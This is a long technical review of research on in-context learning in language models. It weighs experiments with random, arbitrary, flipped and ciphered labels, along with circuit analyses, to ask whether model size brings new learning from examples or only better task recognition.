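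Yoo and colleagues made some of the labels wrong in 17 datasets. In one of their set-ups, accuracy fell by an average of 0.31 points for each percentage point of wrong labels. The datasets with little effect were mostly ones where the models struggled to beat guessing anyway. They also compared five models with 1.5 billion to 175 billion parameters. The effect of correct labels grew with model size up to 6 billion parameters and then levelled off, while accuracy with correct labels kept rising. Taken alone, this suggests that GPT-3, the largest model, beat the 6-billion-parameter model by doing the tasks better, without making more use of the input-label pairs. But the models have different developers, so they differ in more than size.

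### Recognising a task and learning one

Pan and colleagues, in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, set out to measure the two parts of in-context learning separately. They define task recognition by a condition on the model's predictions:

p(y | x, (x₁, y₁), …, (xₖ, yₖ)) = p(y | x, {x₁, …, xₖ}, {y₁, …, yₖ})

Here x is the new input, y is a possible label for it, and k is the number of examples. On the left, the model has the examples as input-label pairs, while on the right it has the same inputs and labels without the pairing. If the two sides are equal, the pairing does not affect the prediction, and all the benefit of the examples comes from recognition.

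They compared three kinds of prompt:

- GOLD has correct labels and natural wording such as "The sentiment is positive". Both recognition and learning can help.
- RANDOM has the same wording with random labels, so only recognition can help.
- ABSTRACT has numbers, letters or symbols for labels and no wording that hints at the task. On Pan and colleagues' account, this measures learning.

Even numbers can carry some meaning, since models tend to associate "0" with negative. To cancel these associations, Pan and colleagues reassigned the symbols to the categories for every test question. They used 16 classification datasets covering sentiment, hate speech, topics, stances, and relations between sentences, such as whether one follows from another. They tested four GPT-3 models (350 million to 175 billion parameters), as well as Meta's OPT (350 million to 66 billion) and LLaMA (7 billion to 65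 billion) families.

With random labels, scores stayed roughly flat in all three families as models grew and as prompts got longer. Even the smallest models benefited from recognition. With eight examples, the smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above guessing and the smallest OPT model about 5. With abstract labels, small models mostly did worse than with random ones, and more examples didn't help them, but large models improved steeply. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with the real ones. The largest LLaMA model still did better with the real ones, but more examples raised its scores with abstract labels.

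These results suggest a way to split the few-shot advantage into two parts:

recognition part = random-label score − zero-shot score

pairing part = correct-label score − random-label score

The recognition part and the pairing part add up to the few-shot advantage. Random-label scores stayed flat as models grew, and zero-shot scores usually rise with size, so the recognition part should, if anything, shrink. The pairing part was small in small models and grew with size. If the same holds for GPT-3's tasks, the growth in the few-shot advantage came from the pairs, and that would be better evidence for the acquisition view than the GPT-3 scores alone. Yoo and colleagues had found no such growth beyond 6 billion parameters, but they used at most 16 examples, and Pan and colleagues found that the pairing part also grew with the number of examples.

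However, a model can use the pairs without learning the task from them. A pair such as "la mer = the sea" helps a model locate the task but teaches it no French, yet this split counts its effect in the pairing part. Random labels also supply false information, which does more harm to a model that makes more use of the pairs. Larger models may have become both better at recognising tasks and easier to mislead, with the two changes cancelling out to leave the scores flat. Arbitrary labels are a better test in this respect, because the pairs are consistent and the labels themselves give no help.

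### "Foo" and "bar" in five model families

Jerry Wei and colleagues compared arbitrary and real labels in GPT-3, in two later OpenAI families, InstructGPT and Codex, and in Google's PaLM and its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM. The three PaLM models, with 8 billion, 62 billion and 540 billion parameters, give the cleanest comparison of sizes because they share training text and procedure. OpenAI had not published the sizes of InstructGPT and Codex, so the researchers assumed that the order of the model names matched the order of their sizes.

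The models had seven tasks. They had to classify film reviews (SST-2) and financial news by sentiment, sentences as subjective or objective, and questions into six types. They also had to identify duplicate questions and hate speech, and judge entailment (RTE), or whether one sentence follows from another text. By default, each prompt had 16 examples per category, with "foo" and "bar" consistently replacing the real labels. Each score comes from 100 test questions, so chance alone can easily shift it by five points.

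On average, small models lost much more than large ones when "foo" and "bar" replaced real labels, and extra examples helped large models more. The clearest jump with model size was on RTE, where PaLM-8B and PaLM-62B stayed around chance and PaLM-540B scored well above it. On hate speech, the jump came between PaLM-8B and PaLM-62B. On easier tasks, such as classifying film reviews and question types, even small models beat chance without many examples, which is evidence against any claim that they can't use arbitrary labels at all.

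The RTE result also lacks a comparison with real labels. Prompts with 16 entailment examples per category were too long for PaLM, so the researchers used eight per category with "foo" and "bar" and left RTE out when they compared PaLM's scores under arbitrary and real labels. If the smaller PaLM models couldn't judge entailment with real labels either, they failed because entailment is hard, and their scores are weak evidence about learning new labels. This is plausible, because the largest GPT-3 model was at chance on RTE even with real labels.

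The two papers conflict on that GPT-3 model, whose few-shot advantage started the argument. Pan and colleagues found that it did as well with new labels as with real ones. Jerry Wei and colleagues found that on many tasks its performance dropped more than that of any smaller GPT-3 model, and they classed it as a "small" model. The choice of label probably doesn't explain the difference, because the largest Codex model did about equally well with "foo" and "bar", numbers, letters and names of fruit. The choice of datasets may explain some of it, because a model matches its real-label score more easily when that score is low.

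With arbitrary labels, the instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM-8B scored 9.6 points higher on average than PaLM-8B and nearly matched PaLM-62B. It scored 28 points higher than PaLM-8B on film reviews but 23 points lower on classifying sentences as subjective or objective. PaLM-8B's low scores therefore don't show a limit set by size, since a model of the same size can be much better at using new labels.

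### What the examples have to supply

A prompt that calls favourable reviews "foo" gives a new name to an existing category. With two categories, there are only two ways to assign the names, so an ideal learner that already knew the categories would need one example. With six question types, there are 6! = 720 ways, and one example of each of five types is enough. An arbitrary labelling of 20 kinds of input, by contrast, needs an example of every kind.

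The labels "positive" and "negative" indicate that tone matters. With "foo" and "bar", the model also has to work out from the examples that tone, rather than length, subject or style, separates the two groups of reviews. In Bayesian terms, arbitrary labels lower the prior of the intended task and make each example weaker evidence for it. A small model that learns little from each example may then run out of examples before it finds the task. The growth that both groups of researchers found would therefore also appear if larger models were only better at locating tasks.

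The tests differ in how much they leave for the examples to supply:

- A new name for a known category. The examples show which label goes with which group, as in film reviews labelled "foo" and "bar".
- A new category. No concept from pretraining picks out the group, so the examples have to show what belongs in it.
- A new computation. The model has to work out a rule that leads from the input to the answer.

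Nearly all the tasks in the two papers involve only new names. Pan and colleagues concede something close to this in their discussion of limitations, where they say that a model might map the patterns in a prompt back to concepts from pretraining, and that this could count as "an advanced form" of task recognition. For sentiment with numbers as labels, this concession undermines most of the claim that the model learned a task. The model learned which labels to use for the answers, which is still more than the small models managed on many datasets.

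### New categories from random words

The concession is harder to apply when the categories are new. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) built tasks out of random words, so that no training text could plausibly contain them. They ran 1,000 prompts per test on the Pythia series of open base models, which have 14 million to 12 billion parameters. In one test, each example is a string of random words followed by a label, and the label depends on which of two marker words the string contains. When the string is just the marker, a model can look up what followed the same word earlier in the prompt, but when ten other words surround the marker, it has to work out which word matters. In another test, the answer is the word at a fixed position in a list of four.

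The table gives the percentage of prompts for which the model's most probable next word was correct. A model that knew the two possible labels and guessed between them would score 50% on the marker tests.

| Test | 14M | 70M | 160M | 410M | 2.8B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker word alone | 6.5 | 25.5 | 55.2 | 97.5 | 96.4 | 99.4 |
| Marker among ten other words | 5.6 | 18.6 | 37.1 | 65.7 | 60.5 | 66.9 |
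| Last of four words | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.2 | 62.6 | 89.3 | 90.1 |
| Second of four words | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 12.8 | 18.4 | 22.4 |

Models below a certain size can't attach a new label to a new word, but 410 million parameters are enough, about the size of the second-smallest model in OpenAI's series. When the marker is among ten other words, scores barely change from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, a thirtyfold increase, and stay not far above guessing between the two labels. Scores keep rising with size only on the tests of word position, and all the models still mostly fail the one on the second word. So there is a threshold, but it is far below GPT-3's size, and models above it still can't work out every simple rule from examples.

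Someone who holds the elicitation view could say that the models still recognise a familiar task here, "repeat whatever followed this word before". Text is full of repetition, so pretraining could well teach it. But that task covers every possible pairing of words and labels, including ones nobody has written down. A model that can do it can pick up new pairings from a prompt, which is what task learning means. Calling this recognition renames the ability and leaves most of the acquisition view intact, except the claim that small models lack the ability. The ability is not fully general, though. When Niu and colleagues had the models continue a repeated sequence, accuracy fell as the words in it became rarer.

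### Ciphers

Arbitrary labels leave the inputs readable, and Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) object in *ICL CIPHERS* that a model can then infer the task from the text and layout alone. They therefore disguise familiar tasks by replacing some of the words in the examples and the question according to a fixed code, so that "love" might become "today" every time. In the control version, the same words get a new random replacement at each appearance, so there is no consistent code to work out. Both versions replace the same words, so a gap between their scores should come from the consistency of the code.

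They tested four base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, chose examples that shared coded words with the question, and put 20 of them in each prompt. On Amazon product reviews, with a code that covered 60% of the vocabulary, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters classified 64.7% of reviews correctly in the control version and 72.3% with the fixed code. This gap rose from 4.7 points with 5 examples to 10.1 with 50. On WinoGrande, a set of puzzles about who or what a sentence refers to, the gap was under two points for all four models. The gaps are small but mostly favor the fixed code, which is evidence that the models learned something from the examples that they couldn't have known beforehand. They could have done this without decoding the text, for example by noticing that reviews containing a certain odd word tend to be negative, but that would also be learning a new mapping.

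The gap between the two versions did not grow with model size. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters beat the 8-billion model on both by similar amounts, so the larger model handled garbled text better but was no better at learning the code. In an experiment by Jerry Wei and colleagues that combined "foo" and "bar" labels with remapped input words, small models generally dropped to chance when 25% to 50% of the words had changed, while large ones usually stayed above chance until 75% to 100%. The experiment had no control version, so it can't show whether the models learned the remapping or relied on the unchanged words. The cipher results suggest that larger models mostly relied on the unchanged words.

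### Points and curves

Linear classification is the test by Jerry Wei and colleagues that comes closest to requiring a new computation. Each input is a list of whole numbers between 1 and 1,000. A hidden rule multiplies each number by its own weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The model sees equal numbers of example lists from above and below the threshold, then has to classify a new list. With 16 numbers per list and 16 examples per category, the largest Codex model beat guessing by 19 percentage points, while the smaller ones beat it by 9 at most.

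A shortcut may explain this apparent rule learning. In the published procedure, the weights come from the same kind of random draw as the inputs, so they are all positive, and lists above the threshold tend to contain larger numbers. With many numbers per list, the plain total and the weighted total have a correlation of about 0.87, so they fall on the same side of their midpoints about 83% of the time. If the threshold were in the middle, a model that ignored the weights and just added up each list would be right that often, well above the 69% that the largest Codex model scored. The Codex model may only have been separating lists with larger numbers from the rest, and that is a familiar category.

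Size didn't reliably help either. All three PaLM models could classify lists of up to eight numbers, and the 8-billion-parameter model did about as well as the 540-billion-parameter one. The researchers infer that something other than size must have improved in Codex. No model from either family beat a support vector machine, a standard statistical method that learns such rules from examples.

Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, gave models a problem that is harder to solve with a shortcut. They generated random curves, some smooth and some jagged, and showed each model up to 49 points from a curve with a little noise added. The model had to predict the curve's height at a new position. They compared its errors with those of a statistical method that was given the process used to generate the curves, which set a practical lower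 limit on error. They also compared them with the error expected from copying the height of the nearest point.

The main tests used Qwen-3 models with 8 billion, 14 billion and 32 billion parameters. Their errors were generally close to the statistical method's and well below those from copying a single example, so copying doesn't explain their accuracy. The models can't have remembered the curves either, because the curves were random. The 14-billion model made noticeably smaller errors than the 8-billion one, but the 32-billion model did not significantly improve on the 14-billion one. Akata and colleagues take this as a sign that gains slow as models grow, but say they would need to test more sizes to be sure.

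The models must have learned the general skill of drawing a plausible curve through scattered points in training, so a defender of the elicitation view can argue that the examples only elicit it. But the heights the models predicted depended on the points in the prompt, and the same skill works for a curve that nobody has drawn before. If this is elicitation, the examples elicit an ability to learn from examples. In these tests, that ability improved with size only between the two smallest models.

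## Flipped labels: following the prompt against the meaning of words

Unlike "foo" and "bar", which give a model no help, flipped labels such as "negative" on every favourable review suggest the wrong answer. The elicitation view, without additions, predicts that the model will still answer according to the labels' usual meanings.

Jerry Wei and colleagues ran this test alongside their experiment with arbitrary labels, using the same five model families and 16 examples per category. They flipped the labels in the examples but scored the models against the original labels. A model that follows the usual meaning of the labels keeps its usual score, while a model that follows the examples gets wrong the questions it would normally get right. If it normally scores 80%, it should fall to 20%. Guessing between two labels scores 50%, so a model has followed the examples only if its score drops well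 below that.

### Which models followed the examples

Small models' accuracy stayed fairly flat as the researchers flipped more of the labels, and often didn't drop below 50% even when every label was wrong. Larger models' accuracy fell a long way. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 went from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with all of them flipped. Following the examples every time would have given it 9.7%, so it still went by the meaning of the words some of the time. If each answer came either from the words or from the examples, it followed the examples on about 84% of the questions. Among the PaLM models, which differ only in size, the lowest score with all labels flipped was 31%.

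Jerry Wei and colleagues conclude that the ability to override a semantic prior, such as the usual meaning of "positive", emerges as models get larger. One might have expected the opposite, since larger models have presumably learned that meaning more firmly.

The largest GPT-3 model doesn't fit this conclusion. Its accuracy fell only to about 50%, which is why the researchers grouped it with the small models. This is partly because it scored at chance on duplicate questions and entailment even with correct labels, so its scores there had little room to show a switch. Still, the model that started the debate fails this test, which means that an ability to override the meaning of words didn't widen its few-shot advantage in 2020.

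The models that passed differ from GPT-3 in more than size, since OpenAI had also instruction-tuned text-davinci-002. However, Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, never did better than guessing at following flipped labels, even with 540 billion parameters. On every dataset, each Flan-PaLM model stuck to the usual meanings more than the PaLM model of the same size. Size alone therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will follow flipped labels, and further training can remove this behaviour.

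### What a failure on this test means

A model can fail the flipped-label test even if it can learn the mapping, because the usual meaning of the words works against the examples. Let e be how far, in log-odds, the examples push the model towards the answer they imply, and p how far the words push it towards their usual meaning. With correct labels the two add up to e + p. With arbitrary labels only e is left. With flipped labels they oppose each other, and the model follows the examples only if e is larger than p.

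The table shows this calculation for three invented models. It assumes that the examples influence the model equally strongly whatever the labels are, and that a model gives each answer in proportion to its probability. The scores use the normal answer key, except with arbitrary labels, where they use the key given by the examples.

| Model | p | e | Correct labels (%) | Arbitrary labels (%) | Flipped labels (%) |
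|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 | 1 | 95 | 73 | 73 |
| Large | 2 | 3 | 99 | 95 | 27 |
| Large, with a stronger prior | 4 | 3 | 99.9 | 95 | 73 |

The small model learns something from the examples, since it scores 73% with arbitrary labels, but on the flipped-label test it appears to ignore them. Strengthening the large model's prior hides its ability in the same way, even though it still learns as much from the examples.

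Flan-PaLM behaves much like the large model with the stronger prior. Its 8-billion-parameter version did better than plain PaLM when the labels were "foo" and "bar", but worse at following flipped labels. Jerry Wei and colleagues infer that instruction tuning helps a model learn new labels, but strengthens its reliance on old meanings even more.

Their appendix has an even clearer case, in which they also flipped the answer key so that a high score meant following the examples. They compared flipped labels with arbitrary ones such as "foo" and "bar", and mid-sized models did far worse with the flipped ones. On film reviews, text-curie-001 scored 74 points lower with flipped labels than with "foo" and "bar". To score that well with arbitrary labels, a model must learn from the examples which reviews belong together, so its trouble with flipped labels must come mostly from what the label words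 mean.

The influence of the labels' usual meanings also varies by task. When classifying sentences as subjective or objective, every model, including the small ones, followed the flipped labels to some extent. Jerry Wei and colleagues say it is unclear why. A weak prior about what these labels mean would explain it, since most people would also find "subjective" easier to reassign than "negative".

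*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) estimates how strongly the examples and the meanings of the words each influence the answers of models of four sizes, the largest with 8 billion parameters, by comparing their answers to paired prompts with normal and flipped labels. The ratio of the words' influence to the examples' influence is 1.03 in the smallest model and falls to 0.92, 0.88 and then 0.73 as the models grow. Combining these ratios with the published margins between the two gives strengths of roughly 1.0 for both in the smallest model, and 3.9 for the examples against 2.8 for the words in the largest. Both influences grow with size, but that of the examples grows faster. The switch from following words to following examples can therefore look abrupt even though both strengths rise steadily.

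This result is evidence that larger models take more from examples, which the acquisition view needs. But it is also evidence against the claim that small models lack the ability, because the examples already strongly affect the smallest model.

### The old meanings never quite let go

If every example added the same amount of evidence, enough of them would overcome any prior. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) tested this in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, using nine datasets and LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models of 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. They recorded each model's predictions after every example, from zero examples to as many as would fit in its context window, and scored them against the flipped labels.

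The models learned the flipped labels well enough to clearly beat guessing. Kossen and colleagues say this contradicts the claim that small models don't change their predictions. Their smallest models were about the size of PaLM-8B, so the disagreement isn't just about what counts as small. They used different models and filled the prompt with as many examples as would fit, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

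But the models stayed much less sure of their answers than with normal labels. Kossen and colleagues measured this by entropy, which is zero when a model is certain and highest when it gives every label the same probability. Entropy was still higher with flipped labels at the maximum prompt length, and because it had levelled off, they doubt that more examples would close the gap. On film reviews, the gap was 0.52 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model and 0.17 for the 70-billion-parameter one, so the larger model was closer to a full switch. On news topics, the larger model had the larger gap, 1.00 against 0.75. For sentences labelled subjective or objective, the gap was at most 0.10 in all three LLaMA-2 models, which again suggests that those two words have only a weak influence on the models' answers.

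A defender of the elicitation view can say that "give the opposite label" is a familiar task that the examples merely locate. If so, stating the task should help a lot. Kossen and colleagues tried three instructions before the examples: that negative means positive and vice versa, that the model should ignore its prior knowledge, and that it should flip the meaning of all its answers. Some helped when there were few examples, but none helped when there were many, and accuracy levelled off below the score with normal labels. The instructions had surprisingly little effect on LLaMA-2 70B at any number of examples. These models may have been poor at following instructions. Still, a model that had found the opposite-label task and was good at it should have done as well as it did with normal labels.

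The same researchers also tested the models on a mapping that no training text could have contained. They collected 109 private messages that two of them had sent each other and asked the models which of the two had written each one. All but one model, an instruction-tuned Falcon with 7 billion parameters, beat chance, and larger models were more accurate. The models may well have known that people write differently, but they can't have known how these two did. So models with 7 billion parameters could learn a new mapping, although even models with 70 billion could not completely replace an old one.

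Training a model further works better than showing it examples in the prompt. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), a model had to decide whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point and answer "No" when it does. It did very badly with only examples in the prompt, but much better after further training on the task.

### Why larger models are easier to mislead

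Following flipped labels is a success in this test, but the same tendency is a weakness when the labels in a prompt are wrong by mistake. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, set out to explain it mathematically. They studied a very simple transformer that predicts a number from a list of features after seeing M solved examples. Its size is the number of features it can use, r, and an optimal small model keeps only the most important ones. If the labels contain random errors with variance σ², the errors add approximately this much to the model's mean squared error:

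noise error ≈ rσ²/M

With 16 examples, noise adds a quarter of σ² to the error of a model that uses 4 features, and all of σ² to the error of one that uses 16. The additional features help the larger model when they matter to the task, but otherwise they only add error from noise.

Shi and colleagues then tested Llama models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters on five tasks with 16 examples, flipping a growing share of the labels. The small models' accuracy stayed flat and was seldom worse than guessing, while the large models' accuracy fell sharply, in both base and chat versions. When they added an irrelevant sentence to film reviews, the 13-billion-parameter model mostly attended to the original review, and the 70-billion-parameter model attended to both sentences.

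The theory explains sensitivity to scattered errors better than it explains following a consistent swap. In the theory's simple transformer, the prediction is proportional to the labels in the prompt, so reversing the sign of every label reverses the prediction, and the smallest model would follow a complete flip as faithfully as the largest. This transformer has no semantic prior, which is what makes the difference in real models. The theory is therefore at most half of an explanation, because it accounts for a larger e, in the sense that larger models take in more of what the examples contain, but leaves out p.

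*Better and Worse with Scale* (2026) found that as models get larger, they get better at resisting misleading context that is related in meaning to the question, but relatively worse at ignoring arbitrary tokens, so larger models are not more distractible in general.

### A measure that could only be zero

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters on eight classification tasks, with up to eight examples in the prompt. It concludes that few-shot prompts can't override the meaning of labels at these sizes, mainly because its "semantic override rate" was zero for every model and task.

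That rate is the share of answers that match both the true label and the flipped label. For a favourable review, the true label is "POS" and the flipped one is "NEG". No answer can be both, so the rate is zero by definition, even for a person or for a model that followed the flipped examples perfectly.

The informative figure is the share of answers that match the flipped labels. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, this was 52.6% on one set of film reviews (SST-2) and 51.6% on another (IMDB). Its accuracy on SST-2 was 92.5% with eight correctly labelled examples and 47.4% with eight flipped ones. Here are the SST-2 accuracies of all eight models with eight examples, by the normal key:

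| Model | Correct labels (%) | Flipped labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1B, instruction-tuned | 84.2 | 66.9 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B, instruction-tuned | 90.7 | 55.8 |
| Gemma 3, 4B, instruction-tuned | 90.7 | 81.6 |
| Mistral, 7B, instruction-tuned | 91.8 | 60.9 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 94.0 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B, base | 91.9 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B, instruction-tuned | 92.5 | 47.4 |
| Gemma 3, 12B, instruction-tuned | 93.1 | 63.0 |

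The base version of Llama 3.1 followed the flipped examples on 62.6% of the reviews, so at least one small model did follow flipped labels, contrary to the paper's subtitle. The instruction-tuned version followed them less, just as Flan-PaLM did compared with PaLM. The effect of flipping the labels didn't consistently increase with model size. The Llama model with 3 billion parameters moved further from its score with correct labels than the Gemma model with 12 billion.

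Accuracy was also still falling quickly at eight flipped examples, the most tested. The base Llama model scored 83.4% with two, 66.4% with four and 37.4% with eight, whereas Jerry Wei and colleagues used 32. Each prompt also opened with an ordinary instruction to classify the review as POS or NEG, which flipped examples contradict, so a model that went by the meaning of the words was following the instruction. The small number of examples and the instruction both make a switch to the flipped labels less likely, so the results understate what these models can do.

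Krishna Kumar describes the models' answers as incoherent, matching neither the true labels nor the flipped ones. This description fits tasks with more than two labels better, because with two labels every recognisable answer matches one or the other. On news stories in four categories, where the examples shifted each label to the next category, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 gave the true label 43.9% of the time and the shifted label 20.8% of the time. More than a third of its answers were neither. The model had evidently stopped relying consistently on the old meanings without learning the new ones.

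The flipped examples even raised accuracy in one case. The same Llama model identified duplicate questions with 40.6% accuracy without examples, 71.6% with eight wrongly labelled examples, and 78.4% with correctly labelled ones. Even with wrong labels, the examples still showed what kind of question to answer and in what form. Pan and colleagues would call this task recognition.

Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, use another measure and reach the opposite conclusion about models with only 1 billion to 1.5 billion parameters. They flipped the labels in 16 datasets, scored answers by the flipped key, and found that examples improved the scores of all their models, including some that aren't transformers. They take this as evidence that the models learn the new associations. But the gain is relative to the score without examples, which is low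 for any model with a strong prior. A model that gives the true label 80% of the time scores 20% by the flipped key. If examples raise that to 45%, it has gained 25 points but still gives the true label 55% of the time. The result shows that examples move even very small models toward the flipped labels, but not that these models come to follow the flipped labels most of the time.

### When every example has the same label

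Small models ignore the meaning of words much more readily when all the examples share one label. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six base models, with 0.8 billion to 8 billion parameters, short descriptions of animals such as "barks, fetches sticks" to label "dog" or "cat". When all eight examples had the label "cat" and the question described a dog, accuracy was 0% in four models, 1% in another and 12% in the last. With a balanced mix of both labels, the same models got 51% to 86%. Accuracy also collapsed with feelings, temperatures and sizes, and with four kinds of animal instead of two.

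These models are well within the range in which Jerry Wei and colleagues saw little response to flipped labels, yet they gave up the obvious answer. This differs from following a flipped mapping, because eight examples that all say "cat" contain no mapping from descriptions to labels. The simplest rule that fits them is to always answer "cat", which a model can do without reading the description. On the Bayesian account, that rule is a reasonable inference. To follow flipped labels, a model has to tell favourable from unfavourable reviews and then reverse the names.

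The last example matters most. When Liu replaced one of the eight examples with a correctly labelled "dog" example, accuracy went from 0% to 100% if that example came last and didn't change if it came first. Kossen and colleagues saw a milder effect when they gave models equal numbers of normal and flipped examples. The predictions leaned towards whichever kind came later.

Liu also used nonsense labels, drawn at random from "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb", so there was no single label to copy and no rule to learn. The models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Even small models apparently treat the labels in the examples as the list of permitted answers, whatever the words mean. Min and colleagues had found that examples help partly by showing the possible answers, and here the same effect lowers performance.

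To see where the answer goes wrong, Liu used the logit lens, a technique nostalgebraist described in 2020. It converts a model's internal state after each layer into a prediction, skipping the remaining layers. In Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, which has 16 layers, the prediction was right nearly 100% of the time at layers 9 to 11, even when every example said "cat". By layer 14 it was right 0% of the time. Liu concludes that the model works out the correct answer and then overwrites it.

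Another experiment supports the second half of that conclusion. Liu ran the model on a prompt with balanced labels and copied some of its internal activity from that run into the run where every example was labeled "cat". Copying from five layers restored 89% of the lost probability of "dog", and layer 14 contributed most. In Pythia, another model with 1 billion parameters, copying from three layers restored 98%. So the examples lower the probability of "dog" at identifiable layers in both models, mostly after the early ones.

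The evidence that the middle layers represent the correct answer is weaker. Liu counted accuracy only on questions whose answer was "dog", so middle layers that leaned towards "dog" for every description would also score 100%. With the balanced prompt, the model's reading was also near 100% in the middle layers but only 49% at the end, which gives some reason to suspect such a lean. Running the same analysis on descriptions of cats would settle whether it exists. If the finding holds, it supports one part of the strong elicitation view, because a small model would have an ability that its answers don't show, although in this case the examples are what hides it.

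In the flipped-label test, copying can also look like a partial switch. A model that repeats a recent label without reading the review gets about half of a balanced set right, and so does a model that follows the meaning of the words about half the time and the examples the rest. Either behavior could explain the 47.4% scored by the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 and the 50% scored by the largest GPT-3 model. Copying alone can't explain the base Llama model's 37.4% or PaLM's 31%, because a model has to use what the reviews say to score so far below guessing.

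## Whether size or training brings the ability

The claim that models acquired in-context learning "at scale" implies that small models lack the ability and that size supplies it. Test scores are weak evidence for either point. A small model may have the mechanism but use it too weakly to change its answers, or it may lack the ability only because its training didn't require it. Researchers have therefore looked for the mechanism inside small models and trained very small networks to see whether they can learn the ability.

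### How a model arrives at "foo" or "bar"

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Andrew Gao and William Gao traced how a model uses arbitrary labels. In one of their prompts, "The soup was cold and the waiter rude" has the label "bar" and "A gorgeous evening with old friends" has the label "foo". After a dozen such lines, the prompt ends with "I would not go back to that place", which the model should label "bar". They worked mostly on Qwen3-4B, a base model with 4 billion parameters.

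The parts they identified are mainly attention heads. At each token, an attention head gives a weight to every earlier token and copies information from the ones with the most weight. Researchers find out what a head does by ablation, which means switching it off and seeing what the model loses. Gao and Gao did this by replacing a head's output with its average over many prompts. They measured the effect on the margin, the natural logarithm of the right label's probability divided by the wrong label's. At a margin of 0 the two labels are equally probable, and at a margin of 2 the right label is about seven times as probable.

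The model stores the examples before it uses them. About twenty writer heads in the middle layers attend from each label back to the sentence before it and add that sentence's class to the model's internal state at the label. The state at "bar" then holds both the label and the fact that it followed a complaint. To check this, Gao and Gao replaced one example's sentence with a sentence of the other class and kept the label. The margin fell by 2.87, mostly through the part of the state that holds the class. Replacing the sentence with a different one of the same class changed the margin by only 0.08.

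At the end of the prompt, the model computes the class of the final sentence. About ninety reader heads in the upper layers compare it with the stored classes and copy the labels of those that match. When Gao and Gao ablated twenty readers together, the margin fell by 0.74, while ablating twenty random heads from the same layers barely changed it. No single reader contributed more than 0.09 to the margin.

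Sixteen heads in the early layers detect whether any label has already appeared, and if one has, their signal switches on the reader heads. Otherwise the reader heads put most of their attention on the first token of the prompt, because attention weights must add up to one, and they copy nothing useful. The model retrieved the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60% to 80% with two and 96% with six.

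About two dozen brake heads suppress whichever label came last. Ablating them nearly tripled the margin, but the model then favoured the last label. These heads therefore counteract the kind of bias that Zhao and colleagues measured in GPT-3 models.

Gao and Gao found the same arrangement in two other models with about 3 billion parameters, SmolLM3 and Llama 3.2, though the particular heads differed and Llama's gate was much weaker. To check that the parts are sufficient, they kept 189 heads working at the end of the prompt and replaced the outputs of the rest with outputs from other prompts. The margin was no lower than in the intact model. Keeping a random set of 189 heads instead lost most or all of the margin.

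### The same parts at four sizes

They then repeated the search in Qwen3 base models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In the table, flipped labels swap the concept's own words, such as "food" on sentences about animals. A positive margin with flipped labels means the model follows the examples. The last two rows add up the effects of ablating heads one at a time.

| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
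| Margin with arbitrary labels | 0.32 | 0.87 | 1.62 | 2.43 |
| Margin with flipped labels | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| Combined effect of the readers | 2.1 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 5.9 |
| Brakes' hold on word meaning | 1.7 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.0 |

All four models have readers, brakes and a working gate, but these produce a smaller margin between the two labels in the smallest model. A margin of 0.32 splits the probability between the labels about 58 to 42, whereas a margin of 2.43 splits it about 92 to 8. The gate doesn't explain the difference, since adding its signal to prompts without repeated labels raised the margin by 1.75 in the smallest model and 1.11 in the largest.

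Gao and Gao attribute much of the flipped-label results to the brakes. Some brakes suppress the usual meaning of the label words, and their combined effect rises with the flipped-label margin at every size. But so does the readers' effect, and four models are too few to show which matters more. The pull of word meaning also grows as models get larger, so the brakes have more to suppress. Adding the brakes' effect to the pull that remains gives a rough estimate of the pull without brakes, and the brakes remove 57% to 61% of that at all four sizes. On these numbers, the brakes' effect grows only about as fast as the pull of word meaning, so it doesn't explain why the examples gain influence relative to word meaning.

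*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) also found working induction heads in small models. These heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. When they were ablated, models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters predicted the next token in artificial sequences no better than chance, and the predictions of a 3-billion-parameter model became much worse. Ablating the same number of other heads made little or no difference.

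One result in Gao and Gao's paper favours the acquisition view. They followed two OLMo-2 models through training, using released versions saved at different points. The 7-billion-parameter model could match sentences by class after 630 billion tokens. The 1-billion-parameter model still couldn't after about 4 trillion, and it never developed the readers. The test was hard because it used four examples with four different labels, and the gate normally blocks the readers in such prompts. Qwen3-4B passes only narrowly, with a margin of 0.24. Even so, size made a difference within the OLMo-2 family, although a smaller Qwen model already has readers.

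These results come from sorting short sentences into two classes, with single-token labels and up to twelve examples. The largest model has 8 billion parameters, so the results don't cover the step from 13 billion to 175 billion, where GPT-3's advantage on analogy questions appeared.

### Only what the model can already tell apart

The readers match the class of the final sentence with the stored classes, so the method fails if the model doesn't represent the class. Gao and Gao tried rules based on word parity, a word's third letter or its digits. They found no simple trace of these classes in the model's state at the end of the prompt, and the model never learned the rules from the examples.

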